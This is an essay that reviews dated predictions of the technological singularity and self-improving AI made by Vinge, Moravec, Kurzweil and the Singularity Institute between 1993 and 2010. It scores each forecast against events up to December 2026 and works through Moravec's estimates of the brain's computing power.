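# Dates predicted for the singularity and for self-improving AI between 1993 and 2010, and how they have fared

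## What was predicted, and how a dated forecast can be checked

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence exists and drives further progress. Between 1993 and 2010, a small group of writers and researchers predicted dates for it, or for the steps they expected to lead to it. They included Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000, hoped to build the first such intelligence.

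By December 2026, some of the predicted dates had passed and others had not. To check a forecast, we also need to know which event the forecaster called the "singularity" and what they meant by giving a year, because forecasters differed on both.

### Good's argument and its vocabulary

The reasoning behind most of the forecasts goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but "more probable than not" could mean a chance only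 slightly above 50%.

The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. This differs from ordinary progress because the improver also gets better. Human knowledge has grown enormously over the past few thousand years, but the brains that do the learning have hardly changed.

An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth that such a loop might produce. Yudkowsky (2007) compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of k more, one initial improvement yields 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all. The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, and the process then dies away. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something else, such as the physics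 of computing, stops it. A laboratory could therefore have AI that improves AI and still see no explosion.

A seed AI is a program meant to start the loop of self-improvement. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described it as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gained to do so again, until it surpassed people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar account in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short answers to that question. He described each cycle as faster than the last and said the whole process might take weeks or hours.

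Human-level AI matches people across the ordinary range of intellectual tasks. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. A chess program doesn't qualify because it is too narrow. The paper also excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they perform far worse than one human brain in many areas, such as real-time conversation.

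### One word, three events

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He traced the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, but thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

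Vinge listed four routes to a superhuman intellect, not all of which require an AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. This makes his forecast harder to score. A network of people and machines might meet his definition but not Bostrom's, which excludes collectives. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach a human insight.

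Kurzweil used "singularity" for something later and larger than human-level AI. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he called the stage at which machines match human intelligence "just the precursor". After that, he expected machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people could no longer follow, and people to merge with the machines. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes the singularity as the culmination of that merger. Kurzweil therefore gave separate dates for the two events, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. The publisher of a more recent book by Kurzweil places superintelligence between them, in the 2030s, so even superintelligence would not by itself be the singularity in his sense.

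Kurzweil's 2029 date is easier to check than his 2045 date. In an interview in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he tied 2029 to a valid Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. People can argue about the rules of such a test, but they can hold one. For 2045, his threshold is machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, questions why anything particular should happen at a billionfold, and why the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already be profound and disruptive enough to qualify. The objection seems right to me as a matter of scoring, because two honest judges could agree on every fact about 2045 and still disagree about whether he had been correct.

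The Singularity Institute meant a third event. Yudkowsky accepted Vinge's definition, which he called the "old" one, and then gave another for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. He defined it for them as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. The institute planned to achieve this with an AI that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend in computer chips that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on.

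In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted the believers into three schools. He placed Kurzweil under accelerating change, Vinge under an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict, and Good and himself under the intelligence explosion. He argued that the mild versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. Extending Moore's law smoothly past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that the future beyond that point is predictable, which contradicts the strong form of Vinge's view. It also assumes that the new minds will not speed up progress, which contradicts the strong form of Good's.

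Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory builds an AI that surpasses people in every field, and that human engineers did all the design work. The event Vinge predicted would have happened within his window of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 would still be open, because people would not yet have merged with machines. The Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI by 2010 would remain unfulfilled, because the AI did not rewrite itself and arrived long after the deadline.

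### Computing power as a clock

Most of the forecasters who gave years got them by extending a trend in computer hardware, usually starting from Moore's law. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, the director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. The line showed the number of components on a chip doubling every twelve months, and he projected 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years.

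Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the number of components on a chip doubles every year, it grows from 64 to about 65,000 in ten years. The same growth takes fifteen years if each doubling takes eighteen months, and twenty if each takes two years. A forecaster who invokes "Moore's law" without giving a doubling time therefore leaves the waiting time uncertain by a factor of two.

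Bostrom pointed out this ambiguity and a second one. Moore had counted components in a given area, while AI forecasters cared about speed, which engineers might find ways to raise without shrinking components. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec and Kurzweil did much the same in practice by asking how much computing $1,000 would buy.

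Moravec measured computing speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), Kurzweil in calculations per second, and Bostrom in operations per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated the scale with robot vision: 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but this is only roughly comparable to 10¹⁴ calculations or operations per second, since an instruction may do more work on one machine than on another. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, took 2.3 million MIPS as about a trillion floating-point operations per second, the unit that most engineers now use.

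The hardware forecasts give dates for brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer fast enough to do the brain's work if it had the right software. Nobody knew how fast that was. Bostrom used a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. That thousandfold spread is only ten doublings on an exponential trend, and he noted that raising his upper figure tenfold would add just three to five years. People who disagreed widely about the brain's speed could therefore still predict dates within a couple of decades of one another.

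Exponential growth also makes a forecast hard to judge before its date arrives. Kurzweil told a parable about lily pads that double in number every few days. Seven doublings before they cover the lake, they cover less than 1 percent of it, so the owner thinks he can safely go on vacation. A nearly empty lake is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast, but it isn't evidence for it either, since a lake that the pads will never cover could look the same.

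A machine's price matters as much as its speed. Moravec expected that owners of a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer would not use it to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The first price is 20,000 times the second, a difference of a little over fourteen doublings. Even at the fastest rate he considered, one doubling a year, the first brain-equivalent household machine could therefore arrive fourteen years after the first brain-equivalent supercomputer.

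Vinge expected that writing the software for self-aware machines would involve many false starts, and that such machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, a predicted date for the hardware is roughly the earliest date for AI, and treating it as the predicted date for AI would misstate the forecast.

### Four kinds of date and how to score them

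A forecast that gives a range of years can be wrong if the event comes before or after that range. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event he predicted fell on either side of his range. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. However, the abstract of Vinge's symposium paper (1993) dated the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence, and somebody could have the means for years without using them.

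A forecast that names a single year is easier to prove wrong than one that gives a range, and it matters whether the forecast says "in" or "by" that year. In his Futurism interview, Kurzweil called 2029 "the consistent date" he had predicted, but he also spoke of human-level intelligence "by 2029". If he meant "by", his forecast would also be right if human-level intelligence arrived earlier.

A target date is the date by which a group aims to finish something, which may not be when it expects to finish. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and added in the same passage that this was "not the most likely date". Missing a target shows that the plan failed without showing that the planner's beliefs about the world were mistaken. But a planner who misses by decades has probably misjudged the work.

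Some forecasts depend on funding, and if the funding doesn't arrive, the forecast hasn't been tested. Bostrom thought that AI researchers might get access to brain-equivalent machines up to a decade after the first one existed, depending on their funding. Yudkowsky expected his institute to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people if it found a major sponsor. He warned that even this might not be enough to meet a date of 2005 or 2010.

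Four verdicts cover most outcomes as of December 2026. Once its date has gone by, a forecast is *passed and right* if the event happened as described and *passed and wrong* if the event did not happen in time. It is *partly right* if it contained several claims and only some came true. It is *still open* if the last year it allows has not ended, or if a condition it depends on has not yet been met.

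An invented railway shows how they apply. In 2000 four people make statements about a new line.

| Statement made in 2000 | If the line opens in 2018 | If there is no line by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "It will open between 2010 and 2020." | Passed and right | Passed and wrong |
| "It will open in 2015." | Passed and wrong, by three years | Passed and wrong |
| "We aim to open it by 2015." | Passed and wrong as a plan; the builder's expectation needs separate evidence | The same, with a larger miss |
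| "It will open within ten years of the government paying for it." | Passed and right if the money came in 2009 or later | Still open if the money never came; passed and wrong if it came in 2015 |

The 2015 forecast came closer to the truth than the table suggests, and the forecast with an eleven-year window was easier to get right. A verdict is more informative when the size of the miss and the width of the window are listed beside it.

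One more verdict, *right hardware, wrong route*, concerns the reasoning behind a date. The route is the method that is supposed to turn computing power into intelligence. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Kurzweil expected scientists to learn the brain's methods by scanning it in ever finer detail. Yudkowsky expected a great deal of original, brilliant programming. The same fast computer could serve all of these methods, so it could arrive on schedule even if the predicted method failed or a different one produced the intelligence.

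Calling such a forecast "wrong" would ignore the part that succeeded, and calling it "partly right" would not identify that part. Grace described this problem when she tested Moravec's figures. If his estimate of the brain was right, her price data and conversion of units were right, and hardware mattered a lot more than software, then the robot revolution should already have been under way in 2015. It was not, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but there was no way to tell which from the absence of robots alone. The difference matters for predicted dates that are still ahead. If the hardware trend broke, every later date that rests on it is in doubt. If the trend held and only the expected method was wrong, a later date could still prove right through a method the forecaster did not foresee.

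## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human intelligence. He wrote the paper for a symposium held on March 30 and 31, 1993, and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A claim about "the next thirty years" therefore expired at the end of March 2023. The paper also gives a window that runs to the end of 2030, so readers reach different verdicts depending on which sentence they score.

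### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge saw the variety of his four routes (AI, networks, interfaces and biology) as a reason for confidence. If each route independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

The routes are not independent, though. Vinge wrote that AI, networks and interfaces all "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware", and added in annotations from 2003 that biology depends on hardware too, indirectly. A break in the hardware trend would set back all four routes, so having four would help much less than the 76% suggests.

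Vinge got his dates from the same trend. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That range is close to Vinge's, but he also expected software to lag behind hardware. If hardware matched the brain only in 2032, his reasoning would make superhuman AI by 2030 very unlikely, so he must have expected the match well before then.

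One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, a gap of about ten doublings. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the gap could be as large as ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings. At one doubling every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in 2007 and the larger one in about 2042. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, the singularity might never happen.

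*Excerpts from The Spike* (Damien Broderick, 2001) describes a talk from February 1995 in which Vinge repeated this reasoning. He conceded that each technology improves for a while and then levels off, but he expected new ones to take over and keep computing power on its growth curve for another three decades. Optimists at the time thought that a machine a hundred to a thousand times better than existing hardware could imitate a human mind. Starting from 1995, a thousandfold gain would take until 2005 if performance doubled every year and until 2015 if it doubled every two years. Even the slower rate would leave fifteen years to develop the software before 2030.

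Vinge thought it "very likely" that intelligence amplification, his term for enhancing people with computers, would be a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He also thought the Internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. So far this ranking looks wrong, because AI has advanced much faster than direct links between brains and computers. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks those links may need decades or even centuries to reach what Kurzweil imagines.

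### From superhuman intelligence to runaway progress

Vinge bases his argument for a runaway on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would run such experiments faster still, so each more intelligent successor would take less time to arrive.

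This shows how a runaway could happen, but Vinge did not estimate how much each improvement would contribute to the next. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the process would explode or die away. A critic made a similar complaint in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Singularity*. Most people would grant that superhuman AI could transform the world over a billion years, the critic wrote, but Vinge made the radical claim that it would probably do so within a few years. The critic thought Vinge had given no analysis to support that timing.

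In his 2003 annotations, Vinge allowed for either a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control lasts a few hundred hours, or a "soft takeoff", in which it lasts decades or perhaps more than a century. He based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on how quickly computer worms such as Slammer had spread, according to an extract from his 2008 essay in Gizmodo. The window of 2005 to 2030 applies only to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, so it would still be right if a soft takeoff began in 2029 and lasted fifty years.

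### Platt's jibe and the dated claims

Vinge's abstract begins with the sentence "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body of the paper he went further, writing that he believed the creation itself would occur in that time. Charles Platt had mocked the way such predictions are always thirty years away, so Vinge also gave calendar dates, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

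The jibe works because the deadline implied by "thirty years away" moves each time the phrase is repeated. Someone who says it in 1963, 1993 and 2023 has promised results by 1993, 2023 and 2053, and a listener who forgets when each promise was made never notices one expire. Vinge's window ran from 12 to 37 years after he wrote. If he had predicted the same range of years ahead in 2010, his window would have been 2022 to 2047.

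The thirty-year belief is compatible with the window, since Vinge could have thought the event likely by 2023 and a delay beyond 2030 surprising. He gave no probabilities, so "surprised" could mean that he saw a 20% chance of such a delay or a 2% chance. An arrival in 2031 would count against his forecast much more heavily if he meant 2%.

### Signs that it was coming, and signs that it wasn't

Vinge expected several symptoms before the event:

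- **Jobs.** Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until predictions of "true technological unemployment" finally came true. Language models now write software and draft reports, so machines have moved up as he expected, but mass unemployment had not followed by December 2026.
- **The spread of ideas.** Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He felt that the delay had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He offered no way to measure this.
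- **Talk of the singularity.** The notion itself would become a commonplace, and it has. In Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*, the novelist John Scalzi remarks that the idea is now so widespread that it no longer seems to have an originator. But an idea can become famous without being true, and Vinge's own writing helped to spread this one.

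In 1993 he also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, the first sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running many processors in parallel. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second in 2008 and 10¹⁸ in 2022.

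By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, that people might have enough computing power but be unable to organize it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware's power then adds the same fixed amount to that effectiveness, so a machine a thousand times faster gains only about ten such steps.

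Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explained how bad software could then also stop the hardware trend. In this scenario, larger and larger software projects fail, customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use well, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends without hitting a physical barrier. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. So far, the opposite has happened. AI developers found ways to turn more computing power into better models, and their demand for fast chips has soared.

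In a talk to programmers, Vinge came closest to predicting how AI has actually progressed. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, included neural nets among the biological models that hardware might at last be powerful enough to run, and suggested that programming could become a matter of training or teaching. He expected such software to use so much computing power that the most wasteful programmers of 2005 would look frugal. This is a fair description of today's language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text instead of writing out rules for them. But he also suggested that programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology or sociology.

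### What Vinge said after 1993

Vinge kept his window for at least seventeen years, with small variations. In *Singular Visionary*, Kevin Kelly (1995) asked him how far he would travel in time, and Vinge chose fifty years into the future. He thought the singularity would happen by then if his ideas were right, and that otherwise people would probably have learned in detail why it could not. This allowed fifteen years beyond 2030, but he was answering a question about time travel and did not withdraw the earlier dates. In a 1997 interview quoted in Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said his estimate had not changed, though he gave its start as 2004. In 2003 he still called the range "reasonable".

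Vinge became more cautious about the method behind the dates. In April 2005, twelve years after basing his forecast largely on a trend extrapolation, he told the programmers, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely scenario that did not involve a catastrophe, which could still mean a probability below 50%.

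In a 2008 essay for *The Singularity*, a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, but he added the condition that the world avoid "showstopping catastrophes". His 1993 forecast had no such exception. A nuclear war in 2029, for example, would leave the 2008 version untested.

Other contributors to the issue disagreed with him. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that machines with recognizably human cognition and consciousness would not arrive before 2030. Brooks and Vinge could both be right, since an AI might surpass people intellectually without being conscious in a human way.

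Vinge gave his fullest later assessment at an AI conference in July 2010, where he said he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, within the same 2005 to 2030 window (Vinge 2010). Computers had reached the petaflop range, and he judged that hardware was still on track with Moravec's chart. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting", and thought that any problems AI researchers failed to solve would also be revealing.

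Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on March 20, 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). His thirty-year deadline had passed almost a year earlier.

### The verdict on each claim

Vinge was right that the singularity would not arrive before 2005, since nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then. The one complication is that he thought such an intelligence could also arise from networks of people and machines. In September 2005 he described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and someone who took that literally could argue that the singularity had happened long before. Vinge plainly did not count this as the singularity, since he still treated it as a future event.

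Vinge's prediction that the singularity would arrive no later than 2030 is still open, with just over four years left. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", but University of Sydney (2026) reports that some experts who use Vinge's definition think we have not reached it. Marcus also rejects Altman's claim and expects no singularity this decade. In his 2007 and 2010 talks, Vinge's standard was creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI systems in December 2026 outperform experts at many tasks but do not meet that standard.

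Even in 2031, people may find it hard to agree on whether Vinge was right. He thought that if humanity and its networks became the superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence of it, and people could keep arguing about whether the singularity had happened. A single AI that outperformed everyone at everything would be much easier to recognize.

Vinge wrote in the body of the paper that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, or by March 2023. That prediction was wrong. He did immediately replace this loose phrase with the window, which is a good reason to treat the window as his main forecast.

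Vinge's forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years is wrong on a strict reading and still open on a loose one. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that catalogues AI predictions, marks it as closed and incorrect because 2023 came "without superhuman intelligence and without the end of the human era". But Popular Science credits Vinge with visions that arguably came true "almost to the exact year", and points to the recent rapid advances in AI.

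The critics quote the abstract, where Vinge predicted only the means to create a superhuman intelligence, so the absence of one does not settle whether he was wrong. Still, the next sentence of the abstract supports the critics: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge was evidently thinking of means that somebody could use quite soon. If having the means requires knowing how to build a superhuman intelligence, the prediction failed, because nobody knew how in March 2023.

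The looser reading requires only that the necessary computers and basic methods existed by early 2023, even if years of work remained. Only a later success could confirm that they did. If a laboratory builds a superhuman AI in 2028, engineers could ask whether the chips and training methods of early 2023 would have been enough to produce it. Vinge would have been right about the means if so, but too early if the system needed a discovery from 2026 or hardware a hundred times more powerful. Rapid progress before 2023 makes the looser reading more plausible, but it doesn't establish how much was still missing.

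## Moravec's forecasts from computing power

Vinge drew on Moravec for his hardware dates, and Moravec based his own on estimates of how much computing a brain does. Moravec took up that question because his robots were slow. At Stanford in the 1970s, he was programming a camera-guided vehicle to avoid obstacles, and the program took several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he concluded that AI researchers' computers were up to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing.

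Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Nobody can predict when such breakthroughs will come, but if AI mainly needs faster computers, and computers get faster at a steady rate, one can try to calculate when it will arrive.

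### From the retina to the brain

The calculation starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its circuits fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own programs that a computer needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

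- 1 million regions × 10 detections a second = 10 million detections a second
- 10 million detections × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the size of the brain relative to the retina = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The result depends on how one compares the two. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. In the 1990s he switched to volume and got 10¹⁴.

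| Basis of comparison | Brain relative to retina | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with the 1998 paper's counts of 100 million and 100 billion | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Neurons, with the ratio implied by the 1988 result | 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Weight, with 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10¹³ |
| Volume | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. That is between six and seven doublings, or about ten years if computers double in speed every eighteen months.

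Moravec defended using volume to scale up from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and other readers. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected natural selection to favor the most computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might not be typical, because it has to be thin and transparent. If that made it unusually efficient for its size, his figure for the brain is too high, but if it ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use, the figure is too low.

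The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thought the retina a very uncertain guide to the brain's computing needs, because it is nearly flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing in the same space. He also preferred to compare the two by counting neurons, and wrote that this made Moravec's estimate one or two orders of magnitude too small. That must be a slip, because the neuron count makes the brain equal to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, fewer than Moravec's 100,000, and so lowers the estimate. In a separate estimate, Sandberg assumed 10¹⁴ links between columns of cortical cells, each carrying 100 signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ signals a second. At one instruction per signal, the brain would need a hundred times the computing power Moravec estimated. Moravec replied that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing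 it".

Moravec supported his estimate by pointing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. At chess, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match does little to confirm the estimate.

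When Moravec estimated that 100 million MIPS would match the brain, he assumed very efficient programs that do the same work as groups of about a thousand neurons. Somebody would still have to write those programs, or find a way to produce them. He thought 100 million MIPS was probably too little to simulate the brain cell by cell, because it allows each of 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second.

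### How the dates moved

Moravec's first forecasts assumed funding that never came. In 1974 he thought engineers might reach a trillion operations a second in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, given a few billion dollars and an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected such a project, and thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could reach that speed in about twenty years.

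His 1978 essay also made a price forecast that failed. At the time, a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a standard AI laboratory machine. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in five years and another factor of 10 in the next five, so that by about 1988 the same money would buy the equivalent of a million such computers and put "human equivalence within reach". By his later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS, hundreds of times less than he had predicted.

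Later writers disagree about what *Mind Children* forecast. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky attributed to Moravec a prediction of human-level AI in about 2010, and some readers answered that the book gave about 2028. The book does not support the 2010 date. Moravec wrote that, on the existing trend, $10 million would buy a supercomputer with the necessary 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. The earlier date refers only to the speed of a very expensive machine. He put "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, and tied it to cheap hardware. He also described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, or about 2038, and would reason far better than they do and move roughly as well. His 2004 account gives the personal computer's price as $10,000 rather than the book's $1,000.

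Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold in the 1990s, but his predicted date for hardware to match it hardly changed, because computers were improving faster than he had assumed. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every two years until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year in the 1990s. In 1998 he predicted that machines with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

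That forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time. In his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec put the gap between a typical personal computer and the brain at a factor of a million, or twenty doublings. From 1999, twenty doublings would take until 2019 if computing power doubled every year, until 2029 if every eighteen months, and until 2039 if every two years. He estimated the wait at thirty or forty years in that article and at two or three decades in the one from 2000, both times "at the present pace".

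Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and to surpass it by 2050. In his earlier book, eleven years before, he had predicted a humanlike robot by about 2038, so his forecast had slipped by about two years. Platt's jibe that results are always thirty years away fits Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s much better than those he made after 1988.

### Supercomputers and thousand-dollar processors

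Moravec's two forecasts for supercomputers both came true early. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that ran at more than 10¹³ operations a second. This was about six years sooner and four million dollars less than he had forecast in 1988. In 1998 he predicted that the largest supercomputers would be "more than powerful enough" within a decade for his higher figure of 10¹⁴. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005, and the fastest machine of 2008 ran at ten times that speed.

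The cheap machines are harder to judge, because Moravec counted instructions and chip makers now advertise floating-point operations. An instruction can be any basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. A floating-point operation is specifically a piece of arithmetic on numbers that may have fractional parts. There is no fixed exchange rate between the two, only a statistical relationship across real computers. Grace used a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom:

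millions of floating-point operations = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Because the exponent is below 1, the number of floating-point operations per MIPS falls as machines get larger. One MIPS corresponds to 2.3 million floating-point operations a second, while 100 million MIPS corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³, or 0.3 million for each MIPS. In 2015 Grace thought computing became ten times cheaper about every four years. At that pace, using 3 × 10¹³ instead of 10¹⁴ moves the date by only about two years.

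Graphics cards, which gamers and AI researchers both buy, give a reasonable test. These are the makers' peak speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at list prices:

| Nvidia card | On sale | Price | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 10¹⁴ |

On this measure, the 1988 forecast of 10¹³ operations for $1,000 by 2030 came true thirteen years early. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls it "remarkably accurate", which is fair for a price forecast that covered four decades. The 1998 forecast came true in 2020 if Grace's conversion is correct. Without the conversion, a $1,000 card still falls short by a factor of nearly two. A $1,999 card reaches the target, and that price is roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

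This makes Moravec's forecast look more accurate than it should, for three reasons. First, a card needs a computer around it, and programs rarely reach its peak speed, but Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs, which measure speed in practice. Second, he was thinking of general-purpose processors, and those in ordinary desktop computers are still roughly a hundred times too slow. Third, he thought the pace might "steepen further", but the 32-bit speed available for around $700 only quadrupled between 2017 and 2025, a doubling every four years.

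In the 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested that specialized chips might reach brain-equivalent speeds much sooner than general-purpose ones. Moravec agreed that modems and graphics hardware were good examples of specialization, but suspected that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". Graphics hardware later delivered the computing power he had forecast, on schedule.

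Grace also questioned Moravec's $1,000 threshold. She pointed out that a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years should be worth about $1 million, so it would be worth buying more than a decade before Moravec's date. The computing power he thought would match a brain already cost about $3 an hour at her 2015 prices.

### Four generations of robots

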